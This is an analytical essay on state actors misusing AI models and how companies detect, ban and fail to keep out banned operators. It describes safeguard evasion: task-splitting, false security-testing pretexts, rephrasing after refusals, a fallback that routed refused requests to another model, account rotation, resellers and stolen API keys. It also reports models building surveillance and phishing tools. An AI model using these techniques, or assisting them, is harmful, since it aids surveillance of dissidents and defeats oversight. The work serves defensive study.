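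The operator had taken messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used them to build profiles of people who might be open to recruitment as informants because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the security services could pressure the family. Claude scored candidates for approachability, advised the operator during live conversations, and formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects were meant for a case officer. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

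Claude was right to refuse to help with interrogation, but it did help to make a list of frightened people with relatives in Xinjiang, which is arguably just as dangerous. The word "interrogation" makes the purpose of a request obvious, while sorting messages into a table by personal circumstances looks like ordinary data analysis.

A similar divide ran through the work of two Iranian units, which Anthropic ties with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. A unit based in the city of Qom used Claude to build, debug and ship several tools:

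- one that identified the people behind accounts on a messaging service
- one that matched phone numbers to identities
- a phishing page for national ID numbers
- a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while it harvested identities from social networks.

The other unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, had Claude build a web front end for a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman records their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action".

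Anthropic banned all 16 accounts, but a member of the Qom unit had already used the extension to collect identities in bulk. Refusing to profile one dissident protects that person for one request, while the software can profile thousands of people and keeps working after the ban. Building the front end for a case-management system is easier to excuse than building the phishing page, because the request looks like a standard programming job that hospitals and courts also commission.

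Anthropic gives a refusal rate for only one of these cases. An Iranian developer, working from free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, used Claude to build malware and a phishing portal aimed at people inside Iran. The delivery pages posed as tools for getting round censorship or as a Farsi news brand, so the likely victims were people looking for those things. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

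The output included fake login pages and a Windows program that recorded keystrokes while the victim used Telegram. According to Anthropic, the developer used Claude to build and test the tools but not to run live attacks.

The case supports the worry about divided work, but it doesn't measure the problem. If "nine out of ten" means ten actual requests, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying refusal rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Anthropic also gives no figure for the divided requests, which matters more. OpenAI (2025) had earlier said its models consistently refused in hacking cases, and had found no evidence that they gave attackers novel offensive capabilities. But a model can consistently refuse openly malicious requests and still supply much of the same work in pieces.

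### What the models refused and what they let through

The harm was explicit in most of the requests that failed. They asked for a plan to discredit a named politician, insults for a named dissident, or real people to label as militants. The requests that succeeded were more often for editing, translation, data analysis or software, and their wording revealed less about their purpose.

A stated link to a government was not enough to trigger a refusal. Anthropic describes another Chinese operator who told Claude to play a public-opinion analyst serving the Chinese government. Claude produced briefings that catalogued dissidents and ethnic minorities as threats to stability. Governments everywhere employ people to summarise the news, so a model that refused anyone who mentioned a government client would also refuse many civil servants doing routine work.

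Clerical requests seem to have been the easiest to get through, even when the document described something alarming. In OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election-interference team in Africa, with a network of local agents and large-scale events. Other prompts outlined a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI mentions no refusal, though it also found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals.

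The difference from the Takaichi case is small. That user asked ChatGPT to help develop a plan, while the Rybar user asked it to edit an existing proposal. Operators who can write their own first draft may therefore get more help than those who ask the model to start from nothing, which would favour experienced propaganda offices over beginners.

Some operators asked only for things a model would be unlikely to refuse. The Russians who promoted the International Burke Institute asked ChatGPT for short posts and channel logos, and told it to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. The last request resembles an ordinary one, since many people who write in a second language want to sound like native speakers. OpenAI reports no refusals in this case.

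Explicit requests were more likely to fail, but a patient operator could often find a version that worked. The request for guidance on the ten citizens was as explicit as any in these reports, and Claude still fulfilled it on a second attempt. Antoniuk reported that the Russian campaign in Latin America, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The operators may have disguised that request or asked openly. In the Uyghur case, Claude's refusals held, as far as Anthropic reports.

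Operators can also take a refused request to another model. In the best-documented example, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. A later version included an automated test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of that code, because the developer had presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The method isn't specific to biology, so a propaganda contractor could use it too.

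In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described actors doing surveillance work who moved to open-source models after safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. Klein didn't separate the effect of refusals from that of bans, so his remark can't show that refusals alone drove anyone away.

### Why these cases give no refusal rate

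Investigators caught every operator described here, and a company chose to publish each case. The cases show what can happen after a refusal, but not how often it happens, and this selection biases the evidence in two opposite directions.

The first distortion makes refusals look less effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 state operators each make one openly harmful request and the model refuses them all. Seventy stop using the model. The other 30 rephrase their requests and continue, and investigators eventually catch 10 of them. The published cases would then contain 10 refusals, all of which the operators got round, even though the model had turned away 70 of the 100 operators. Those 70 would leave records too short and dull for anyone to write up. They may also have switched to another model, so even if we knew that 70 had left, we would not know how many operations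 had stopped.

Operators who never trigger a refusal distort the record in the opposite direction. Suppose another 100 operators ask only for translation, editing and ordinary code, the model refuses none of their requests, and investigators miss 95 of them. At most five would appear in the public record. A tally of refusals in published cases would make the safeguards look better than they are, because operators who were never refused are the least likely to appear in those cases.

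These cases are also weak evidence of how Fable would respond to the same operators. The Takaichi refusal dates from October 2025, and all the misuse in Anthropic's September report, apart from one case of illicit distillation, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

To measure a refusal rate, a company would have to draw a random sample of requests from all the accounts it had linked to state operators, including those that left after a single refusal. It would then count how many requests the model declined, and how many of those succeeded later when the operator asked in another form. This would still leave out operators the company had never identified. Neither OpenAI's February report nor Anthropic's September report contains such a count.

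## How companies find and ban the accounts behind an operation

A company learns of an operation from its own systems or from an outside lead. Anthropic lists its sources as detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then have to establish what the user was doing, find the same people's other accounts, and judge who those people are. After the ban, the company builds new detections and shares some of what it has learned with others.

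Companies seem to discover most operations themselves. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says outside tips led it to two of the nine influence operations, and its own detections or investigations led it to the other seven.

### Why a flag is not enough

Software has to screen conversations first, because no staff could read millions of them. Anthropic trains its systems to detect signs of campaign planning, target selection and propaganda writing. Hackers can also trigger detection by using a model persistently. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-based group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and develop tools for intrusions. This activity triggered Gemini's safety systems, and Google disabled the group's assets.

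Because state operators are a tiny share of all users, most flags can be wrong even when the detector is accurate, so acting on flags alone is a problem. For example, say a service has 10 million accounts, of which state operators run 200. A detector that flags 95% of the operators' accounts and 0.1% of the others would flag 190 operator accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

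In general, the share of correct flags is

*pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

where *p* is the proportion of accounts that operators run, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When *p* is this small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. A detector that caught all 200 operators would still be right less than 2% of the time, whereas one with a tenth of the false alarms would be right 16% of the time.

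Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring a second signal, such as a connection to a server that a known operation has used. Suppose this signal detects 90% of operators, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and is independent of the first. About 171 operators and 100 other accounts would trigger both.

| Signals required | Operators flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
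|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 190 | about 10,000 | 1.9% |
| Both, with independent false alarms | 171 | about 100 | 63% |
| Both, with overlapping false alarms | 171 | about 2,000 | 8% |

The last row shows the result if the two signals are not independent. A reporter investigating a network of fake accounts may ask Claude to analyse propaganda and also visit the network's sites, triggering both signals for the same innocent reason. If 20% of the accounts that the first signal wrongly flagged also triggered the second, about 2,000 false flags would remain. Requiring both signals also means that the company misses 19 operators whom the first had caught.

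Even in the favourable case, an automatic ban would cut off 100 innocent users along with the 171 operators, so people have to review the evidence. If each review took two hours, ten analysts would need a year to review the accounts flagged by the first signal, while one analyst could review those flagged by both in about 14 weeks.

Two hours would cover little of a state case, where the material may be in several languages and much of the evidence is outside the company. To confirm that Claude's output had reached Russian state media, Anthropic compared it with published posts and found an exact match on Sputnik Africa's X account. An investigation can also grow. OpenAI began one by looking into AI-written social media posts and ended up examining the International Burke Institute's whole website, including an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

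### Tips from outside

A tip is most useful when the text itself contains few clues. According to Anthropic, most of what the Russian-speaking operator in Bangui produced looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. The operator had told Claude to avoid formatting typical of machine-written text.

All Eyes on Wagner, which supplied the tip, had a kind of evidence that an AI company does not have. Its *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 pages of leaked documents from Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Russian mercenary company Wagner and now controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to the documents, Politology spent $1,525,105 on influence in the Central African Republic in the first ten months of 2024.

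The documents also list a $22,750 budget for 39 articles about Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese aid consultant whom Wagner men seized in May 2024. Radio Lengo Songo, the station that broadcast the operator's Claude-written material, had published Figueira's photograph under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. Figueira spent almost two years in detention. Neither All Eyes on Wagner nor Anthropic connects Claude with that campaign, but the campaign shows how much harm the station's stories could do.

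With this lead, Anthropic could search for accounts that matched a known organisation instead of waiting for suspicious text to appear. The company says the project's reporting helped start its review and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then concluded that the operator was Politology's local media coordinator.

Companies also alert each other to misuse. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had resumed misusing ChatGPT, and Anthropic then looked for related activity in Kenya. It found an account whose owner requested tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them sound spontaneous. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

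The operation was small and may not have been linked to a state. Anthropic rated it Category One, found no government involvement, and noted that the same user had advertised shops with the same template. But exchanges like this one also matter for larger operations because, as OpenAI observes, threat activity seldom stays on one platform.

### Linking accounts and identifying the operator

Once investigators have one account, they look for others with the same owner. Shared infrastructure is often the most direct evidence. LKM's 70 or so seemingly independent news sites all ran from a single deployment, which Anthropic traced to one account.

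Some technical links are much weaker. In two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, the users connected through the same commercial VPN exit. Many unrelated customers can share such an exit, so the link needs support from other evidence, such as similar work for the same kind of client.

Companies can use operators' habits to link accounts that share no infrastructure. Anthropic linked at least four people to official media of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, although their accounts had no technical connection. All of them followed the same playbook on a shared AI agent platform and repeatedly referred to the group's leadership. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts ran a program that always requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts. Opening another account is easier than rebuilding a working program,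 so a pattern like this may persist after the operator switches accounts.

When an attacker uses a stolen account or key, banning it would punish its rightful owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who rotated stolen API keys so that malicious requests mixed with those of the keys' owners. In such cases, investigators have to separate the attacker's requests from the owner's.

Operators often supply the evidence that identifies them. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location but then told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. Some of their documents carried official footers, and Anthropic checked the staff's roles against public sources.

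Users also lie about who they are. A person who had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be an American defence manufacturer. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer and banned the account, though it could not identify which one.

### The ban and what follows it

Anthropic commonly bans the "organization" as well as the account. This seems to be a customer record on its service, since one Iranian malware developer had 16 organisations with a single user in each. In its weapons cases, the company defines disruption as banning every account it could link to the actor, so any account it failed to link stays open.

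A ban also can't take back what the model has already produced. The Malian surveillance platform runs on the customer's own machines with a locally hosted model, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but left the platform running.

One reason to share indicators is that a social media company can use them to find a network's posts, which Anthropic has no power to remove. For LKM, Anthropic released the identifier of the shared deployment and a sample of the fake outlets with their X accounts. In the Bangladeshi case, it sent indicators to the platforms that carried the videos.

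Finally, companies build new detections based on the operation's habits. Google also uses its findings to train Gemini to refuse similar requests, and Anthropic says it is doing the same after a case where Claude helped a police academy student list ten citizens for "control". Some of the examples used in refusal training therefore come from enforcement.

A record of past operations can help a company recognise a returning operator long afterwards. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI connected a new set of accounts to a Russian operation that it had exposed a year earlier, and judged the activity consistent with the work of a marketing company. The earlier exposure had not stopped the operator from resuming its work.

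### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of a single investigation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

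The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences.

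Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and using it to get in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions.

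Claude's errors slowed the attackers, who had to check its results. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

The false story worked long enough for the attackers to launch their campaign, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the campaign ran at several operations per second, far faster than people could have worked by hand. A request to scan one network is routine for a security tester, but scanning many organisations at that speed is much less so.

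Anthropic took ten days to establish the extent of the campaign, even though its investigators used Claude extensively to go through the data. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so we cannot tell how quickly its systems detected it.

The bans may not have ended the intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had given other teams their access to victims' networks for longer-term use, and a spy who already has a working login may no longer need Claude. The warning therefore probably helped the organisations already breached more than the bans did.

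### How much GTG-20006 took

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for the Russian-speaking espionage group that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers associated with the Russian state.

Anthropic found that more than 20 organisations appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates this by describing the campaign as having "hit" more than 20, since some may have appeared only in the group's plans.

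The confirmed thefts were still extensive. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

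It also broke into at least three companies that manage Wi-Fi for hotels, and used their systems to direct guests to malware. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft described the same technique in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, which gave defenders another source to help them recognise it.

Anthropic doesn't say when the group first used Claude, but the work must have lasted more than a few days. The group spent several days on the drone software alone, and it had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access automatically. It also registered its own devices with victims' email systems to keep access to compromised accounts. Losing Claude would slow new attacks, but victims would still have to find and remove those devices themselves.

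### A study of 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 are extreme cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

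They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts rather than multiplying them, so a user who built working malware still got a substantial score even when investigators knew of no victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

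Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. GTG-1002 used 30, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, but GTG-1002 received the maximum score because it had Claude link the techniques into an almost autonomous operation. A detector that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it with those much less dangerous accounts. Anthropic says it is now developing signals for automated, multi-step work.

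The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more ambitious, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The researchers also limited the sample to accounts with enough detail to classify. An account that Anthropic banned after one or two suspicious requests would have left little to analyse, so the study probably overrepresents accounts that lasted longer.

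Guru and colleagues do not report the figures most useful for judging enforcement against states: separate results for state operators, how long accounts were active before the ban, and how many innocent users the detectors flagged. Their study describes the attackers Anthropic caught in some detail, but it can't show what share of attackers Anthropic catches.

### Knowledge of the operator and warnings to victims

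A company can learn things from an investigation that it would not learn from a refusal. In the Takaichi case it learned them from status reports, and such paperwork is a recurring source. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a section on internal reporting for both the Russian and the Iranian campaign it covers.

In the Russian campaign, OpenAI learned about much more than the text the model had written. The fake research centre presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI found Russian operatives appeared to control the centre through an invented person. Refusing to write a post for the centre would not have revealed this to anyone, including the local researchers who worked there in good faith.

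A company that knows the targets can also warn them. Anthropic notified organisations in the GTG-1002 case and contacted victims of criminals associated with the ShinyHunters extortion group. Warning individuals looks harder. In the case of the Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic reports that it banned the accounts and is tracking the operator's digital signature, but it does not mention warning the people the operator had profiled. Such a warning could itself endanger them if the wrong person read it.

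### Whether to watch or to stop an operation

An investigator who finds one account can ban it at once or watch it for a while. Watching may reveal further accounts, the operation's targets and its client. Banning the account alerts the operator, who may then abandon the remaining accounts before anyone has linked them. But while the company watches, it is knowingly letting the operator use its model.

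The harm done by waiting to ban accounts depends on the operation. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A day's delay during such an intrusion would be hard to defend. A company can usually wait longer when the accounts are producing propaganda that nobody reads, though not before an election.

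A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban seems to have come at least two months after the vote. Even a successful investigation can come too late to stop false claims from spreading before an election.

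Companies also have options between the two. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts one after another while it continued investigating. Google can respond to distillation by leaving access open but degrading what the copied model learns. A similar trick would be riskier with hackers, who might damage a victim's systems with faulty code.

For intrusions, banning accounts as investigators find them seems the better default. Investigators can still study the conversations the company has kept, so they lose only the chance to see what the operator would have done next. The case for waiting is stronger when the known account is minor and there are signs of a much larger operation behind it. Anthropic's published outline of its process includes no rule for this choice.

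### The privacy cost of monitoring

All of this requires the company to keep users' conversations and sometimes have people read them. Better detection protects privacy as well as saving time, because staff look through fewer innocent people's accounts. In the illustrative example, staff who reviewed every flag from the first signal would look through the accounts of about 10,000 innocent people to find 190 operators. With two independent signals, the number of innocent people would fall to about 100.

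Those reviews can be intrusive. While investigating a Chinese-speaking hacking group, Anthropic found that two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. These details helped show who was behind the operation, but ordinary users also tell Claude about their studies and job interviews. In a Russian case involving software for attack drones, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight contained only ordinary freelance work, which it could hardly have known without examining them.

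The records may also contain personal data about the operation's victims. When a security bureau asks Claude to compile a file on a dissident, the AI company may end up with a copy. Keeping it could help investigators warn the dissident, but the file could also leak from the company.

There are few stated limits on this work. Anthropic says in its outline that it shares findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public when relevant. The outline does not specify how long investigators may keep conversations, who may read them, or what evidence they need before they start. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data so that readers of the study could not identify the users, but this does not limit internal review.

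Forrester reported that Anthropic retains data from Fable for 30 days. A short retention period protects ordinary users but makes slow operations harder to see. If an operator spread a job evenly over 90 days, investigators who first noticed it at the end would have only the last third of the record.

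## How banned operators get back in

In May 2026, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. It worked with partners to take down the relays that carried the platform's traffic, and shared its findings with the other affected AI companies and with government authorities. According to Anthropic, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were working through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

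A ban closes an account, but the person behind it still has the same job, budget and use for the model. To return, they have to appear to be a different user. A company can recognise a returning user by their location, sign-up details, account history and prompts, and each of the usual ways back in hides only some of these signals.

### Hidden locations and foreign phone numbers

The simplest method is to connect through a VPN or a rented server in a country the company allows. This hides the user's real network address, and therefore their country, from the company. A foreign phone number gets past a second check, the confirmation code sent at sign-up, because the number appears to belong to a permitted country. The company still has the conversation, which is often enough to recognise a banned operator.

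The three Iranian propaganda bodies whose staff told Claude where they worked had used both methods. Anthropic identified them as the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of a government ministry; a provincial propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The staff could hardly have avoided naming their institutions, given the work they wanted done. The first body had Claude prepare a nine-part plan for influence abroad under its official branding, as well as plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Someone who asks only for social media comments has much less need to reveal an employer.

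OpenAI found that the Russians who promoted the International Burke Institute reached ChatGPT through VPNs but wrote their prompts in Russian, and that one of them repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of posts from a set of Telegram channels. Language alone proves little, because Russian speakers live in many countries, but most people promoting an Israeli think tank in English would not need those summaries.

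Investigators can look for returning users among new accounts, but an operator can let an account age before misusing it. The Russian freelancers who wrote software for attack drones opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the project in mid-May, so a check limited to recent sign-ups would have missed them.

A hidden location is also poor evidence of a harmful purpose. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company can still ban such users for breaking its regional rules, without showing that they did any harm. This makes enforcement simpler, but a count of banned accounts may then include many civilian scientists as well as propagandists.

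### Many accounts in rotation

When an operator spreads work over many accounts, investigators see only a small piece of it in each account's history, and banning one account leaves the others running. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts was producing fake news in support of the Awami League, a party then out of power. Anthropic found no evidence that the party or any state directed or paid for the work.

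The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The program always asked for 15 headlines and three stories at a time, so it ran about 100 times, or three or four times per account if the operator used the accounts evenly. A single account would not have looked like a large operation. But rotating accounts did not change the pattern of the program's requests, and Anthropic, which expects the operator to open new accounts, has built detection around that pattern.

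The number of accounts an operator can keep open depends on how fast they open new ones and how long each one lasts:

*open accounts = accounts opened per day × average days before a ban*

Suppose an operator needs 3,500 accounts at a time and each lasts ten days. It has to open 350 a day. If the AI company bans accounts twice as fast, it has to open 700. At an assumed $20 per account, the operator's daily cost rises from $7,000 to $14,000, which a large technology company could easily pay. A propaganda team that needs only five accounts would go from opening one every two days to one a day. Faster bans make both operators work harder but probably wouldn't keep either out.

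Automation makes it even easier to replace banned accounts. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked hacking group, UNC6201, that tried to use a publicly available script to register premium accounts. The script is supposed to complete the whole sign-up, including the tests meant to block automated registration and the text-message confirmation, and then cancel the subscription immediately. Some operators also exploit free trials, so AI companies pay for part of the misuse. A company may still notice that many accounts signed up and cancelled in the same way.

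### Proxy resellers

A proxy reseller's customer doesn't need an account with the AI company, because the reseller forwards each request through one of its own accounts and passes back the answer. The AI company sees the reseller's address, payment details and sign-up information rather than the customer's. The reseller may also spread one customer's requests across many accounts and send many customers' requests through the same account, so an account's history may not be the record of a single person's use.

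Anthropic found one reseller account that had been opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it within days. One of them took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. This kind of evidence identifies the reseller and can justify closing the account, but it doesn't reveal who the customers were.

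State hackers can also run their own relay. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that UNC5673, a China-linked group that has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used publicly available software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling hides how much any one person is using the models. It also weakens a ban by a single company, because the group already has accounts with the others.

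Some routes leave investigators even less evidence. The virologists' platform reached Claude through a service with "zero data retention", which keeps no record of conversations. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, and Anthropic's investigation began when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. After the bans in May, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. An influence operation on such a service would be harder to catch, because its requests are less likely to trigger a classifier.

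Resold access is also helping attackers more generally. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen, largely because hacking frameworks were widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It was describing attackers in general, not states in particular, and it didn't separate the effect of open models from that of resellers, so we can't tell how much of the rise a crackdown on resellers would have prevented.

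Buying from a reseller carries risks for the customer too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed a program that stole their Anthropic credentials. The group then sold the credentials to other resellers. Some real resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude that intermediaries had logged. A security bureau that sends a dissident's file through a reseller can't know who will keep a copy. This risk might deter a careful intelligence service, but many of the operators in these cases were not careful.

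### Keys stolen from legitimate customers

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the AI company knows which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer. Customers often leave keys by mistake in public code, mobile apps or websites, where thieves search for them. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks that are billed and attributed to its owner.

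Stolen API keys are the hardest case for enforcement because the account information is genuine but describes the key's owner rather than the thief. The owner may be a real business with a valid payment card and months of ordinary use, and a ban would cut off that business. Request volume is also a poor way to detect the theft. If a software firm sends 50,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500, the firm's traffic rises by 1%, which is within normal variation. If the thief spreads those 500 requests over ten such keys, each customer's traffic rises by 0.1%.

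The provider can still look for differences between how the owner and the thief use a stolen key. Something is probably wrong if an accounting firm's key is suddenly used to probe foreign websites for weaknesses, but the same requests may look normal if the key belongs to a security-testing company.

The French-speaking hacktivist who rotated stolen keys, an individual rather than a state, used them to run a campaign for a month in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist wrote a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. The campaign targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. At least 14 of the 42 organisations the hacktivist was tracking suffered a break-in. The stolen data included lists of party members and donors, and the hacktivist built a site where visitors could search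 by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic does not say how it discovered the campaign, or whether any of the keys' owners noticed first.

A company can cancel a stolen key without closing the customer's account, but the thief may have other keys. Cancelling the key also won't keep the thief out if the thief has malware on the customer's computer. The credential-stealing programs that Anthropic describes kept collecting new login sessions after a victim's account had been reset. In one ShinyHunters case, the criminals used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

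AI companies have limited control over the supply of keys, because most leaks happen on other companies' systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in March 2026 a criminal group claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects. One was LiteLLM, which programmers use to connect their software to several AI providers, so the attack may have exposed many customers' keys. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt to reach that model failed, but the criminal stole production keys from one AI vendor.

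Anthropic doesn't report any state espionage group using stolen keys, but the proxy services that supply Chinese AI companies do use them. State hackers routinely steal credentials, so they could presumably obtain keys too.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Those AI companies have provided the largest test of enforcement against organisations with money and staff. Distillation on an industrial scale takes a very large number of answers, so a company that wants to copy Claude's reasoning has to keep thousands of accounts open while Anthropic tries to close them.

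The companies are commercial firms, and the case for calling them state-linked is thin. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the campaigns as "likely" known to the Chinese government, which could have known about them without ordering them.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. They worked mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, which connected through home internet addresses and used disposable emails and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic counted over 151 million between May and July 2026.

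Anthropic had given an earlier count in a June letter to US senators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported 25,000 fake accounts. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic did not reconcile these figures with the later ones in its September report.

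If both totals count the same kind of traffic, at least roughly 122 million exchanges must have come after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either the campaign sped up after Anthropic had found it, or investigators later linked more of the traffic to Alibaba. In either case, the bans had not stopped the campaign by early June.

Public exposure doesn't seem to have stopped other companies either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February of sending more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts. All three appear again in the September report. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges during 14 days in July to DeepSeek alone.

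Some campaigns were much harder to spot from a single account than others. The last column below divides the requests evenly among the accounts, which is only an approximation.

| Company | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | peak day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
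| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

At the peak of Alibaba's activity, each of its accounts sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night. No person types at that rate, though a legitimate program might send requests that often. Moonshot's six requests a day per account are what an ordinary user might send. Its accounts may have been busier at other times, since Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July. Spread over the same accounts, that would be nearer 50 a day each, which is still unremarkable. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Claude is available, so little about any one of them would have stood out.

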